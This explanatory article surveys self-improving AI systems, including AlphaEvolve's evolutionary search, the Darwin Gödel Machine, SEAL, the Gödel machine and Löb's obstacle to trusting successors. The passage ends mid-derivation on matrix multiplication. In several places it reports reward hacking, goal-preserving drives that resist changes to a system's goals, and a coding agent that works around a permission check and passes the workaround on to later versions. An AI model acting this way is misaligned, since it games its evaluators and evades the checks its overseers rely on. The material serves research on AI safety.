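# Self-improving AI systems: AlphaEvolve, agents that rewrite their own code, and language models that update their own weights

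## Which parts of an AI system can be changed, and by whom

A self-improving AI system changes something its own performance depends on: the code around a language model, the numerical weights inside the model, or the software and chips used to make the next model. Researchers have discussed such systems since the 1960s and have built small ones since the 1980s. Language models that write working programs have made the subject practical, because much of an AI system is code. But "self-improvement" covers very different cases, and disputes about it are often about what exactly changed and what people held fixed.

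### Models, scaffolds and training

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Ordinary software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this to produce answers, essays or programs. The function's behavior depends on its weights, which are the numbers inside the network. A large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights by training. They run the network over a great deal of text, measure how badly it predicted each piece, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while the system around it changes.

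A model on its own only returns text. The scaffold, which some papers call the "harness", is the ordinary code around the model. It consists of the prompts (the instructions and background the model receives), tools such as a command line, files that serve as memory, and the workflow that determines what happens after each reply. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "agent" for a model that a scaffold runs in a loop, where it acts, observes the result and acts again, rather than answering once. A better scaffold can make an agent better at its tasks without any change to the model.

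Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, notes that models still acquire new knowledge very inefficiently from small, specialised collections of text, which makes fine-tuning a wasteful way to teach facts. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it can work without example answers to copy. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code, no person needs to score the attempts. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this automatically scored training with several recent gains in coding and mathematics, but doubts that they carry over to work that a program cannot score.

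An evolutionary algorithm can work without changing a model's weights. It keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of some of them (variation), scores the copies, and favors the high scorers as parents for the next round (selection). Programmers used to write the rules for altering candidates by hand, but in newer systems a language model reads a few good programs and proposes an edit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model produces the mutations and a scoring program, typically written by the user, takes the place of biological fitness. Such systems usually store earlier programs in an archive and choose parents from more than the current best, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful several edits later.

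Reinforcement learning and evolution both depend on an evaluator, the program or test that scores each candidate and so determines which changes are kept. An evaluator can be very simple. If the problem is to find the largest graph (a network of points and lines) with a given property, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. Most goals are harder to specify. When the score only approximates what people want, a system can raise the score without achieving the intended goal, which researchers call reward hacking.

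### Five things that can change

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one step of any improvement process as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

where *X* is the thing under modification at step *k*, *Φ* is the feedback about how well it does, and *I* is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. This is bookkeeping more than theory. It is useful because it forces anyone who claims self-improvement to say what *X* is, and *X* can be at least five different things.

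An AI system may improve a program for some outside task, such as assigning jobs to machines in a data centre, without changing itself. Liu and colleagues likewise hold that a revised piece of work, even one that people keep, does not improve the agent unless the revision also changes something the agent uses again.

An agent that can write code can also edit its own scaffold. For example, it might add a better tool for searching files or a step that reviews each answer before submission. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, observe that such changes are typically fast and easy to reverse, while changes to the weights are slower but consolidate gains more stably across tasks. The people in charge can also read an altered line of code and undo it, but nobody can read the effect of fine-tuning directly from the numbers it changes throughout a network.

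Changes to the weights count as self-modification when the model contributes to its own training, for instance by writing the examples. In SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes "self-edits", text that serves as training data or training settings, and fine-tuning on that text then updates the model's weights.

An AI system can also contribute to self-improvement indirectly, by improving the software and hardware used to train its successors. If it speeds up a calculation used in training, or simplifies a circuit on a chip, the next model takes less time or money to train. The present system doesn't change, and the successor is more capable only if its developers use the saved time or money to improve it.

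Finally, *X* may be the improver itself, the procedure that proposes and selects changes. Liu and colleagues give two early examples. STOP, a program for improving code, edits its own code, and Promptbreeder evolves prompts along with the instructions for altering them. However, a system may rewrite how it proposes changes while an evaluator it cannot change still judges every result.

In practice, a scaffold edit can also affect the improver. If one agent both solves programming tasks and rewrites its own code, a change that makes it better at programming should also make it better at rewriting itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this holds only when the task resembles the rewriting. An agent that got better at poetry would not necessarily get better at modifying its own code.

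### Four systems compared

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its scaffold and keeps the variants in an archive. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Hyperagents (2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | Who wrote the evaluator |
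|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for outside tasks; optionally, part of its own prompts | The language models, the search procedure, all code that the user has not marked for change | The user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | The language model, the tasks, the rule for choosing parents, the step that writes instructions for improvement | The makers of public coding benchmarks |
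| SEAL | Its own weights | The tasks and the outer training procedure | The researchers |
| Hyperagents | Its own scaffold, including the part that proposes changes | The language model, the tasks, the number of rounds, the rule for choosing parents (in the main experiments) | The researchers, partly from existing benchmarks |

AlphaEvolve fits the label "self-improving" least well. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user marks the blocks of code that can be changed and supplies a function that scores the outcome. Most of the programs it has worked on are unrelated to AlphaEvolve itself, such as those that search for mathematical objects or rank machines in Google's data centres. But one target was part of a routine for training Gemini, the family of language models on which AlphaEvolve runs. A faster routine could help Google build a better Gemini, which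 would in turn improve AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues describe this as a novel instance of Gemini optimising its own training. That description is fair, but the loop is long and depends on people, who chose the target, put the new code into service and decide what to train next. AlphaEvolve can change one part of itself more directly. A language model can write some of the instructions in its prompts, and the system evolves these alongside the programs.

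Hyperagents lets an agent change more of itself than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written step examines the agent's code and past results and produces an instruction for what to improve next, and the agent cannot alter that step. Hyperagents puts the corresponding logic inside the program the agent can edit. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator and the language model outside that program to preserve safety, prevent the system from gaming its score, and keep runs comparable. They add that every real system has some fixed parts, if only its hardware and its objective. Self-modification is therefore a matter of degree, and none of the four systems can rewrite every part of itself.

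Nobody approves each edit in systems like these. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal determines which changes are kept, while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In the third, a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review. Nearly all the work in their survey falls into the second group, though they caution that the most advanced work happens inside companies and is visible only as far as the companies publish it. A human evaluator's contribution is easy to underestimate. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own rules of thumb for solving problems, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

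### Where the idea came from, and what people mean by it

The usual starting point is a 1965 passage by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, in words quoted by Salvaggio, that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine, he wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

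Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, including design, whereas the systems in the table start from much less. The argument also doesn't require a program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets it as describing a feedback process in technology, which could equally take place in a research organisation of people, AI agents and computers. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to texts of 2001 and 2007 about a "seed AI", in which the defining feature was growth in the system's ability to improve, not only in its performance at tasks.

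That requirement has since loosened. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some leading companies count any use of AI feedback in making models as recursive self-improvement, while others mean AI that does the whole job autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter definition, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), covering Anthropic's research agenda, instead applies the term to AI that helps speed up AI research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News story, that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. His claim is plainly right under the loose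 definition and wrong under Anthropic's, though the two sides may agree on all the facts.

Part of the difficulty is that the definitions involve two different properties: autonomy, the share of the work that AI does without people, and recursion, whether a gain makes later gains easier to find. AlphaEvolve can work autonomously without recursion, searching for a mathematical object for days without human help and being no better at searching afterwards. A laboratory whose engineers use each model to build a better one may have recursion with people involved at every step. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) bases its definition on recursion and treats full autonomy as a further possibility. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, includes both, describing an AI system that creates a better one, which then creates an even better one.

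Technical papers also disagree about what the term covers. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that work on software agents now applies it to loops that improve something outside a frozen model, such as its prompts or tools. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses it when a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this test because the modified agent carries out the next modification. Liu and colleagues require a controlled comparison of the old improver with the new one, because they argue that a series of ever stronger agents does not show that the improver has become better at producing gains. For what they call open-ended recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues also require that the system modify the criteria for improvement and that no external standard stay fixed. None of the four systems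 in the table meets that condition.

Salvaggio raises a more basic doubt about what the "self" is supposed to be. *From AGI to ASI* in effect treats the word as purely structural, meaning only that the process refers back to itself. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, allow outside evaluators and even teacher models, as long as the loop runs automatically once people have started it. These answers are consistent, but Salvaggio still has a point. A model that trains a successor keeps its own weights, so a line of models improves, along with the company that runs them. It is sensible to keep the strict sense of "recursive", in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next, and to say in every case what changed and who scored it.

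The evidence comes in several kinds. A proof establishes what must be true of any program that meets its assumptions. A controlled experiment can show that a particular change caused a gain on a particular test, and the records of a search can show which steps were responsible for the result. Observing systems in use captures effects at full scale but seldom isolates their cause. A growth model shows only what would follow if its assumptions were true.

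## What can be proved about a program that rewrites itself

A proof would be the best evidence about a self-modifying program, because it covers even cases that nobody has tried. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, call the design the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement. No working system has come near that ceiling, and the obstacles led later designers to take another route.

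### How the Gödel machine works

The machine runs once, from time step 1 to *T*, and executes two programs in parallel. A problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for a proof that justifies changing the code.

The searcher works from axioms, statements that the designer supplies and the machine treats as true. They describe how the hardware passes from one state to the next, what each operation costs, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also describe the machine's own initial code. That sounds circular, but a program can print its own text, so nothing prevents a program from containing its own description. Finally, the axioms define a utility function, a formula that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. Schmidhuber's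 standard example is the expected sum of all future rewards:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = *E*[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

Here *s* is the state of the machine at time *t*, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r* is the reward at each step, and *E* is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

The searcher runs many small programs whose output is a proof. They can affect the proof only through six fixed instructions, such as "add an axiom" or "apply a rule of inference", so an invalid step cannot get in. They can also write out a candidate replacement for the machine's code. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a line of this form:

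*u*(switch to the candidate at time *t*₁) > *u*(carry on without switching at time *t*₁)

The machine then checks that *t*₁ has not already passed, waits until then, and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of carrying on, includes the possibility that the searcher will find a better rewrite later. Proving the inequality therefore proves that switching now is better than waiting for anything the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is that, given consistent axioms, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in this sense, for any utility function that someone can write down formally. A small improvement that blocked a large one later would fail the inequality. Later rewrites need no separate theorem, because the utility of switching includes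 the effects of any changes the new code will make to itself.

The machine is "globally optimal" only relative to its axioms, utility function and initial searcher, and it may never find a proof. If it doesn't, it keeps using its original problem solver for as long as it runs. Consistency is also a weak condition, since consistent axioms can still be false of the actual chip or environment, and what the machine proves from them may then be false too. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, and sketches a version whose theorems hold only with some probability.

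The theorem also does not protect against a badly chosen utility function. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most reward by repeating a single pleasurable action as fast as possible. A provably optimal self-modification may then be to delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to save time.

### Why nobody has built a useful one

One obstacle is how long the search takes. The searcher gives short proof-writing programs far more time than long ones. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program 30 instructions long gets about 1 part in 10³⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber proves that the method is slower than the fastest suitable proof-writing program only by a constant factor, but for a program of this length the constant is around 10³⁰. A computer that runs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 30,000 years to run 10³⁰ steps. The machine could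 in principle rewrite its searcher to remove the delay, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

The other obstacle is that the benefit of most interesting changes is an empirical question, and a faster computer would not change that. Suppose a coding agent has a command line and a file editor, and someone proposes adding a tool that runs a project's tests and summarises the results. A proof could establish that the summary lists every failing test, but whether the agent then fixes more bugs depends on how the language model uses the summary. The model might rerun the tests until it runs out of time, or start repairing a failure unrelated to the bug. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to explain why they gave up on proof. They say a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

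With fixed weights and a fixed source of randomness, the model is a deterministic calculation, so whether the tool helps on a given list of 100 tasks can in principle be proved. But the only practical way to prove it is to run the agent on those tasks, which is the same as testing it. A proof about tasks that are not on the list would need an axiom about which tasks will come, and nobody can derive that axiom from the agent's code.

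Schmidhuber's design allows this kind of evidence. One of the six instructions turns an observed part of the machine's state into a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. A Gödel machine could try out the testing tool, record the results as theorems, and derive conclusions from them using its probability axioms. Those conclusions would still depend, as in an ordinary test, on the assumption that future tasks resemble the trial ones.

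Some good rewrites also can't be proved to be good. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit its formal system can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, he argues, where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That seems too hasty, since engineers hardly ever prove that a change will help. They try it, keep it if it seems to work, and remove it if it later causes trouble.

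### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, limits a machine's ability to check that a rewritten program is safe, even if the machine doesn't try to prove that the rewrite is beneficial. The theorem covers any property of input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

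For example, suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "never outputs the word DELETE, whatever the input". For any program *H* and input *x*, we can write a program *Q* that runs *H* on *x*, discards *H*'s output, and outputs DELETE if *H* finishes. *Q* has the property exactly when *H* runs forever on *x*, so applying the checker to *Q* would tell us whether *H* stops on *x*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

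Verifying a program that rewrites itself may still be possible. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that accepts the programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some that are in fact safe. A Gödel machine treats usefulness the same way. Schmidhuber answers the objection from Rice's theorem by saying that the machine ignores rewrites whose usefulness is undecidable. This approach misses some improvements, but designers can reduce the loss by allowing only rewrites in a form that is easy to check, such as code in which every loop has a fixed limit.

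The theorem also assumes programs with no limit on memory or running time. Schmidhuber points out that its infinite domains hardly matter for a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events. A neural network with a maximum input length is a finite function, so in principle someone could list all its outputs and inspect them. For a real language model, the list would be far too long to inspect. The practical difficulties are therefore the size of the calculation and the lack of a formal definition for properties such as "does no harm".

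### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

A checker that approves single actions is not enough for self-modification, because a successor will take actions that its predecessor never considered. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled the problem with "tiling" agents, whose decision procedures approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats across generations like tiles on a floor.

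Suppose a parent program acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a child that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. The parent can't check each of the child's future actions, so it needs a general argument: the child will perform an action only if *T* proves the action safe, and whatever *T* proves is true, so the child's actions will be safe. The problem is the claim that whatever *T* proves is true. To use it here, the parent must prove in *T* that □*φ* → *φ* for every sentence *φ* of the form "this action is safe", where □*φ* means "*T* proves *φ*".

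Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. It states that if *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* proves *φ*. So the parent can prove "if the child proves this action safe, it is safe" only for actions that the parent could prove safe without the child.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, and let *T*′ be *T* with "not *φ*" added as an axiom. Then *T*′ proves "not □*φ*", the statement that *T* does not prove *φ*. This amounts to proving that *T*′ is consistent, because *T*′ is inconsistent only if *T* proves *φ*. By Gödel's result, *T*′ must therefore be inconsistent, so *T* proves *φ*.

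A parent program can approve a child that reasons in a weaker formal system than its own. For example, if the parent adds to *T* the axiom that everything *T* proves is true, it can approve children that reason in *T*. Those children must then give their own children a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the last, even though the goal is self-improvement.

The Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster search is useful only if it finds good rewrites, and the machine would have to prove, in its own system, that proofs it has not yet found will lead to good rewrites. Schmidhuber replies to worries about later rewrites that the machine makes the first change only if that change is provably useful for all later ones. This describes the inequality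 correctly but does not explain how the machine could obtain such a proof.

Researchers have since found ways around parts of the obstacle. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can first prove that the environment has convenient basic properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) then showed that a causal graph, a map of which events influence which, is such an environment if it has a specific structure. Another approach gives up certainty and uses probabilistic reasoning, to which Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from this observation and studies agents that maximise expected utility.

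Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, a response to every possible observation, in one calculation. They assume that utility depends only on outward behavior. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that behaves identically without it and scores the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already worked out all its responses makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

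They therefore prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one action at a time and does not know its later choices in advance. The proof requires strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must rate its best future action at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work. *Understanding Trust Project Update*, by the same author, describes the follow-up as an incremental improvement.

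All these results concern whether an agent would have a motive to change itself, but they leave out the reason real systems do it, which is to choose better actions or use less computation. In the model, the agent already picks the action it expects to be best, and computing that choice takes no time or resources, so self-modification has nothing to improve.

How much the Löbian obstacle matters also depends on what stays fixed when a system rewrites itself. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, suggests that researchers might make easier progress by assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm beneath a very capable AI. The four systems compared earlier all have something similar, an evaluator that the system cannot change. The evaluator scores each successor, so the system doesn't have to prove that its successor is trustworthy.

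### Would a self-modifying system protect its goals?

The logical obstacle concerns whether a system could verify that a successor shares its goals, which is a separate question from whether it would want such a successor. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would protect their goals, improve themselves, and behave roughly like the rational agents of economics. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

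A goal-directed system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal. If it can edit itself, one possible action is to change that goal. The system would then work toward the new goal and probably serve the old one less well, so the change is a bad idea when judged by the old goal, the only one the system has when it decides. The Gödel machine behaves this way by construction, because it can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the present one.

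Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to make their goals more explicit. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he describes a chess program that is also meant to play checkers. The program has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function can record those weights.

Whether a program would accept a change to its own goals depends on how it evaluates the change. Take a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins, and suppose it expects to win 60 this year. It could replace that utility function with one that always returns 1,000. If it judges both futures by its present function and predicts that the edited version would stop trying to win, it compares 60 wins with roughly none and rejects the edit. If it scores each future by the function it would have then, it compares 60 with 1,000 and accepts. If it uses its present function but doesn't predict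 that the edit would affect its play, it expects 60 wins either way and has no reason to reject the edit. So the conclusion that a program will reject such an edit requires that it have stable goals, predict what the edit will do, and judge that prediction by its present goals.

Today's self-modifying systems meet these conditions poorly. A language model has no explicit utility function, and different prompts can lead it to pursue very different goals. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent proposes an edit based on records of its own failures, and test results determine what happens to the edited version. The agent never uses its own goals to compare the future with the edit to the future without it. Such a system could drift from its original aims over many edits without resistance. Omohundro's argument is better read as a conditional forecast that becomes more relevant as systems acquire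 steadier goals and better foresight. Researchers have already recorded models reasoning about how training might change them.

A system that met all of Omohundro's conditions could still try to keep its goal and fail, because it might misjudge the effect of an edit. If it required proof before making an edit, it would face the limits set by Löb's theorem.

### What testing gives up

Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proof with evidence from coding benchmarks, and the other practical systems also rely on scores. If the extra testing tool helps, a benchmark can show it, whether or not anyone could have proved it. But the designers gave up a guarantee over all cases that satisfy the axioms, because a score covers only some cases.

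Statistics can recover part of the guarantee under some conditions. Suppose someone tests one agent on 200 tasks drawn at random from the same source as its future tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score differs from its true success rate by more than ten percentage points is at most 2*e*^(−2 × 200 × 0.1²), or about 4%. Now suppose a search tries 80 agents on those tasks and keeps the highest scorer. The simplest way to cover all 80 is to add their individual bounds, but the sum is nearly 300%, which guarantees nothing, and the winner may have been lucky. Testing the winner on held-out tasks, which the system never saw while it was being improved, restores the original bound, but only if future tasks come from the same source.

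A benchmark score also measures only what an agent can do now, whereas the Gödel machine's inequality counts everything a rewrite makes possible later. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the score of a coding agent that edits itself is an unreliable guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues recognised that a search guided by test results can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves. Their archive of earlier agents lets the search branch from other designs, but it can't show that the search has found the best one.

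A test score also reflects only what the test measures. A Gödel machine's utility function could include a penalty for breaking a security rule, and a proof would then have to account for that penalty. A benchmark that just counts completed tasks has no such penalty. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong et al., 2026) describes how a coding agent might find a workaround for a permission check, receive a high score for the task, and store the workaround as a reusable skill. Later versions could inherit it while their scores continued to rise.

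## How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs, and what it has found

AlphaEvolve relies on scores instead of the proofs that the Gödel machine required. In mathematics this often sacrifices little certainty, because a computer can check a finished object completely. The kissing number problem, for example, asks how many non-overlapping spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A program can confirm the arrangement, regardless of how it was found, by checking that every sphere touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap.

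### One round of the search

The user's starting program must be complete, but it can be crude, with functions that only return a constant. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The user's scoring function, called "evaluate", returns one or more scores, where higher is better. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program trains a neural network to classify images. The marked blocks contain the network's design and training settings, and "evaluate" returns the network's accuracy and other measures.

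Each round starts with a sampler, ordinary code that picks a parent program and a few others as inspiration from the database of earlier programs. The sampler puts their code and scores into a prompt, along with instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers. It can also choose randomly between alternative wordings to get more varied replies. In the image example, the prompt contains a parent with 86.2% accuracy and an older program with 79.6%.

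A Gemini model then proposes edits. Each edit consists of a passage copied exactly from the parent and the text that should replace it. In the example, the model increases the number of blocks of layers in the network from three to six and changes the rule for updating the weights. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. If the program is very short, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block of code instead.

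The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash generates ideas faster, while Pro is more capable and generates better ones.

AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, called the child, through tests of increasing difficulty. A child that crashes on a small case never reaches the longer tests, which saves computing time. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, which AlphaEvolve spreads over many machines. A separate call to a language model can grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues also found that using several scores often improved results even when the user cared about only one. They suggest that programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples to learn from.

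AlphaEvolve then adds the child and its scores to the database, and later rounds can use it as a parent. Many rounds run at once, so a slow evaluation does not delay the other rounds.

The instructions that a language model writes for AlphaEvolve's own prompts evolve in a similar way, in a separate database.

### Keeping the population varied

If AlphaEvolve generated new programs only from the best one so far, its population would soon consist of near-copies of that program. Novikov and colleagues say its database was inspired by two older methods of avoiding this problem, MAP-Elites and island populations.

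MAP-Elites sorts candidates by features other than their score. Suppose the features are a program's length and its running time, each divided into ten ranges. That gives a grid of 100 cells, and each cell keeps only its highest-scoring program. A new program that is short and slow competes only with the program already in its cell. If the new program scores 70 and the existing one scores 65, the new one replaces it, even if a long, fast program elsewhere scores 90. The sampler can pick parents from any occupied cell, so unusual designs continue to have descendants.

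An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately. Parents come from within one island, and good programs are only occasionally copied to another. An early success can therefore take over its own island without immediately displacing programs on the others, which gives those islands time to evolve different approaches. One simple way to combine the methods is to give every island its own grid. Novikov and colleagues don't specify which features AlphaEvolve uses or how often programs move between islands.

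### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Like AlphaEvolve, it used a language model to alter programs and an evaluator to score them. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins.

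FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. FunSearch used small models trained only on code, did not benefit from larger ones, and needed millions of model replies. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, gives the model much more background information, and typically needs only thousands of replies.

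Both systems search among programs even when the user wants a mathematical object. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains why with a graph problem in which 50 points must be connected by as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search would start from a random graph and add or remove one line at a time. It can easily reach a graph that no single change improves but is far from the best. The best graph is highly regular, and a short program can generate it. Most of the mediocre graphs have no short description, so a search among short programs tends to avoid them.

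One reply from a language model takes far longer than changing one line in a graph, so AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the object. Each program runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 or 1,000 seconds, and starts from the best object that earlier programs found. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One model reply can thus start a search through millions of candidates. Early in a run, the successful programs tend to be broad searches that improve quickly on a poor start. Later ones specialise in small refinements, and several programs in sequence often produce the final object.

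*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this a new form of recursion, because the optimisation method is itself being optimised. That describes what happens within a run, but the process is not recursive in the strict sense, since the language model does not get better at writing search programs.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation in graphics, scientific computing and neural networks. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices is to compute each of the 16 entries of the result from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. Each entry takes four multiplications, for a total of 64.

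In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to save products by adding entries together first. For 2×2 matrices *A* and *B*, the ordinary method needs eight products. Strassen's needs seven:

*p*₁ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂)
*p*₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂
*p*₃ = (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂)*b*₁₁
*p*₄ = (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂)
*p*₅ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂)
*p*₆ = *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁)
*p*₇ = (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂)

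Sums and differences of these give all four entries of the result. For instance, the top right entry is *p*₁ + *p*₂, which multiplies out to the correct value, *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂.

Strassen's formulas never swap the order of a product, so they still work when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications by the same method, for a total of 49. For 56 years, nobody published a method that used fewer multiplications, worked in ordinary arithmetic, and could also be applied repeatedly to blocks in this way. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

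AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for a better method, rather than writing the method directly. A method with 48 products is a list of 48 triples. Each triple specifies which combination of entries of *A* to multiply by which combination of entries of *B*, and where to add the product in the result. Each of the three parts has 16 numbers, one per matrix entry, so a method consists of 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 numbers. It is correct if those numbers satisfy 4,096 equations. The starting program used a standard approach. It chose the numbers at random, measured how far the equations were from holding, and adjusted the numbers to reduce the error.

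This approach often ends with numbers that nearly work, which is useless for an exact method. The evaluator therefore rounded every number to the nearest whole or half before checking. It ran each program from several random starts on several matrix sizes, and scored it on the fewest products it reached and how many starts reached that number. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve changed how the program chose its first numbers, added random noise to help it leave dead ends, and added a penalty that pulled the numbers toward wholes and halves. The resulting program found a 48-product method that uses complex numbers, which have a part involving the square root of −1. Novikov and colleagues report improvements on 14 of the matrix sizes they tried. For example, multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one now takes 63 products instead of 66. For two 3×3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the previous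 best of 23.

### What one product fewer is worth

Saving one product in 49 sounds trivial, but the saving repeats. To multiply two *n*×*n* matrices, divide each into a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, then divide every block in the same way, until the blocks are single numbers. This takes log₄ *n* levels. If each level needs *r* products, the total is

*r*^(log₄ *n*) = *n*^(log₄ *r*)

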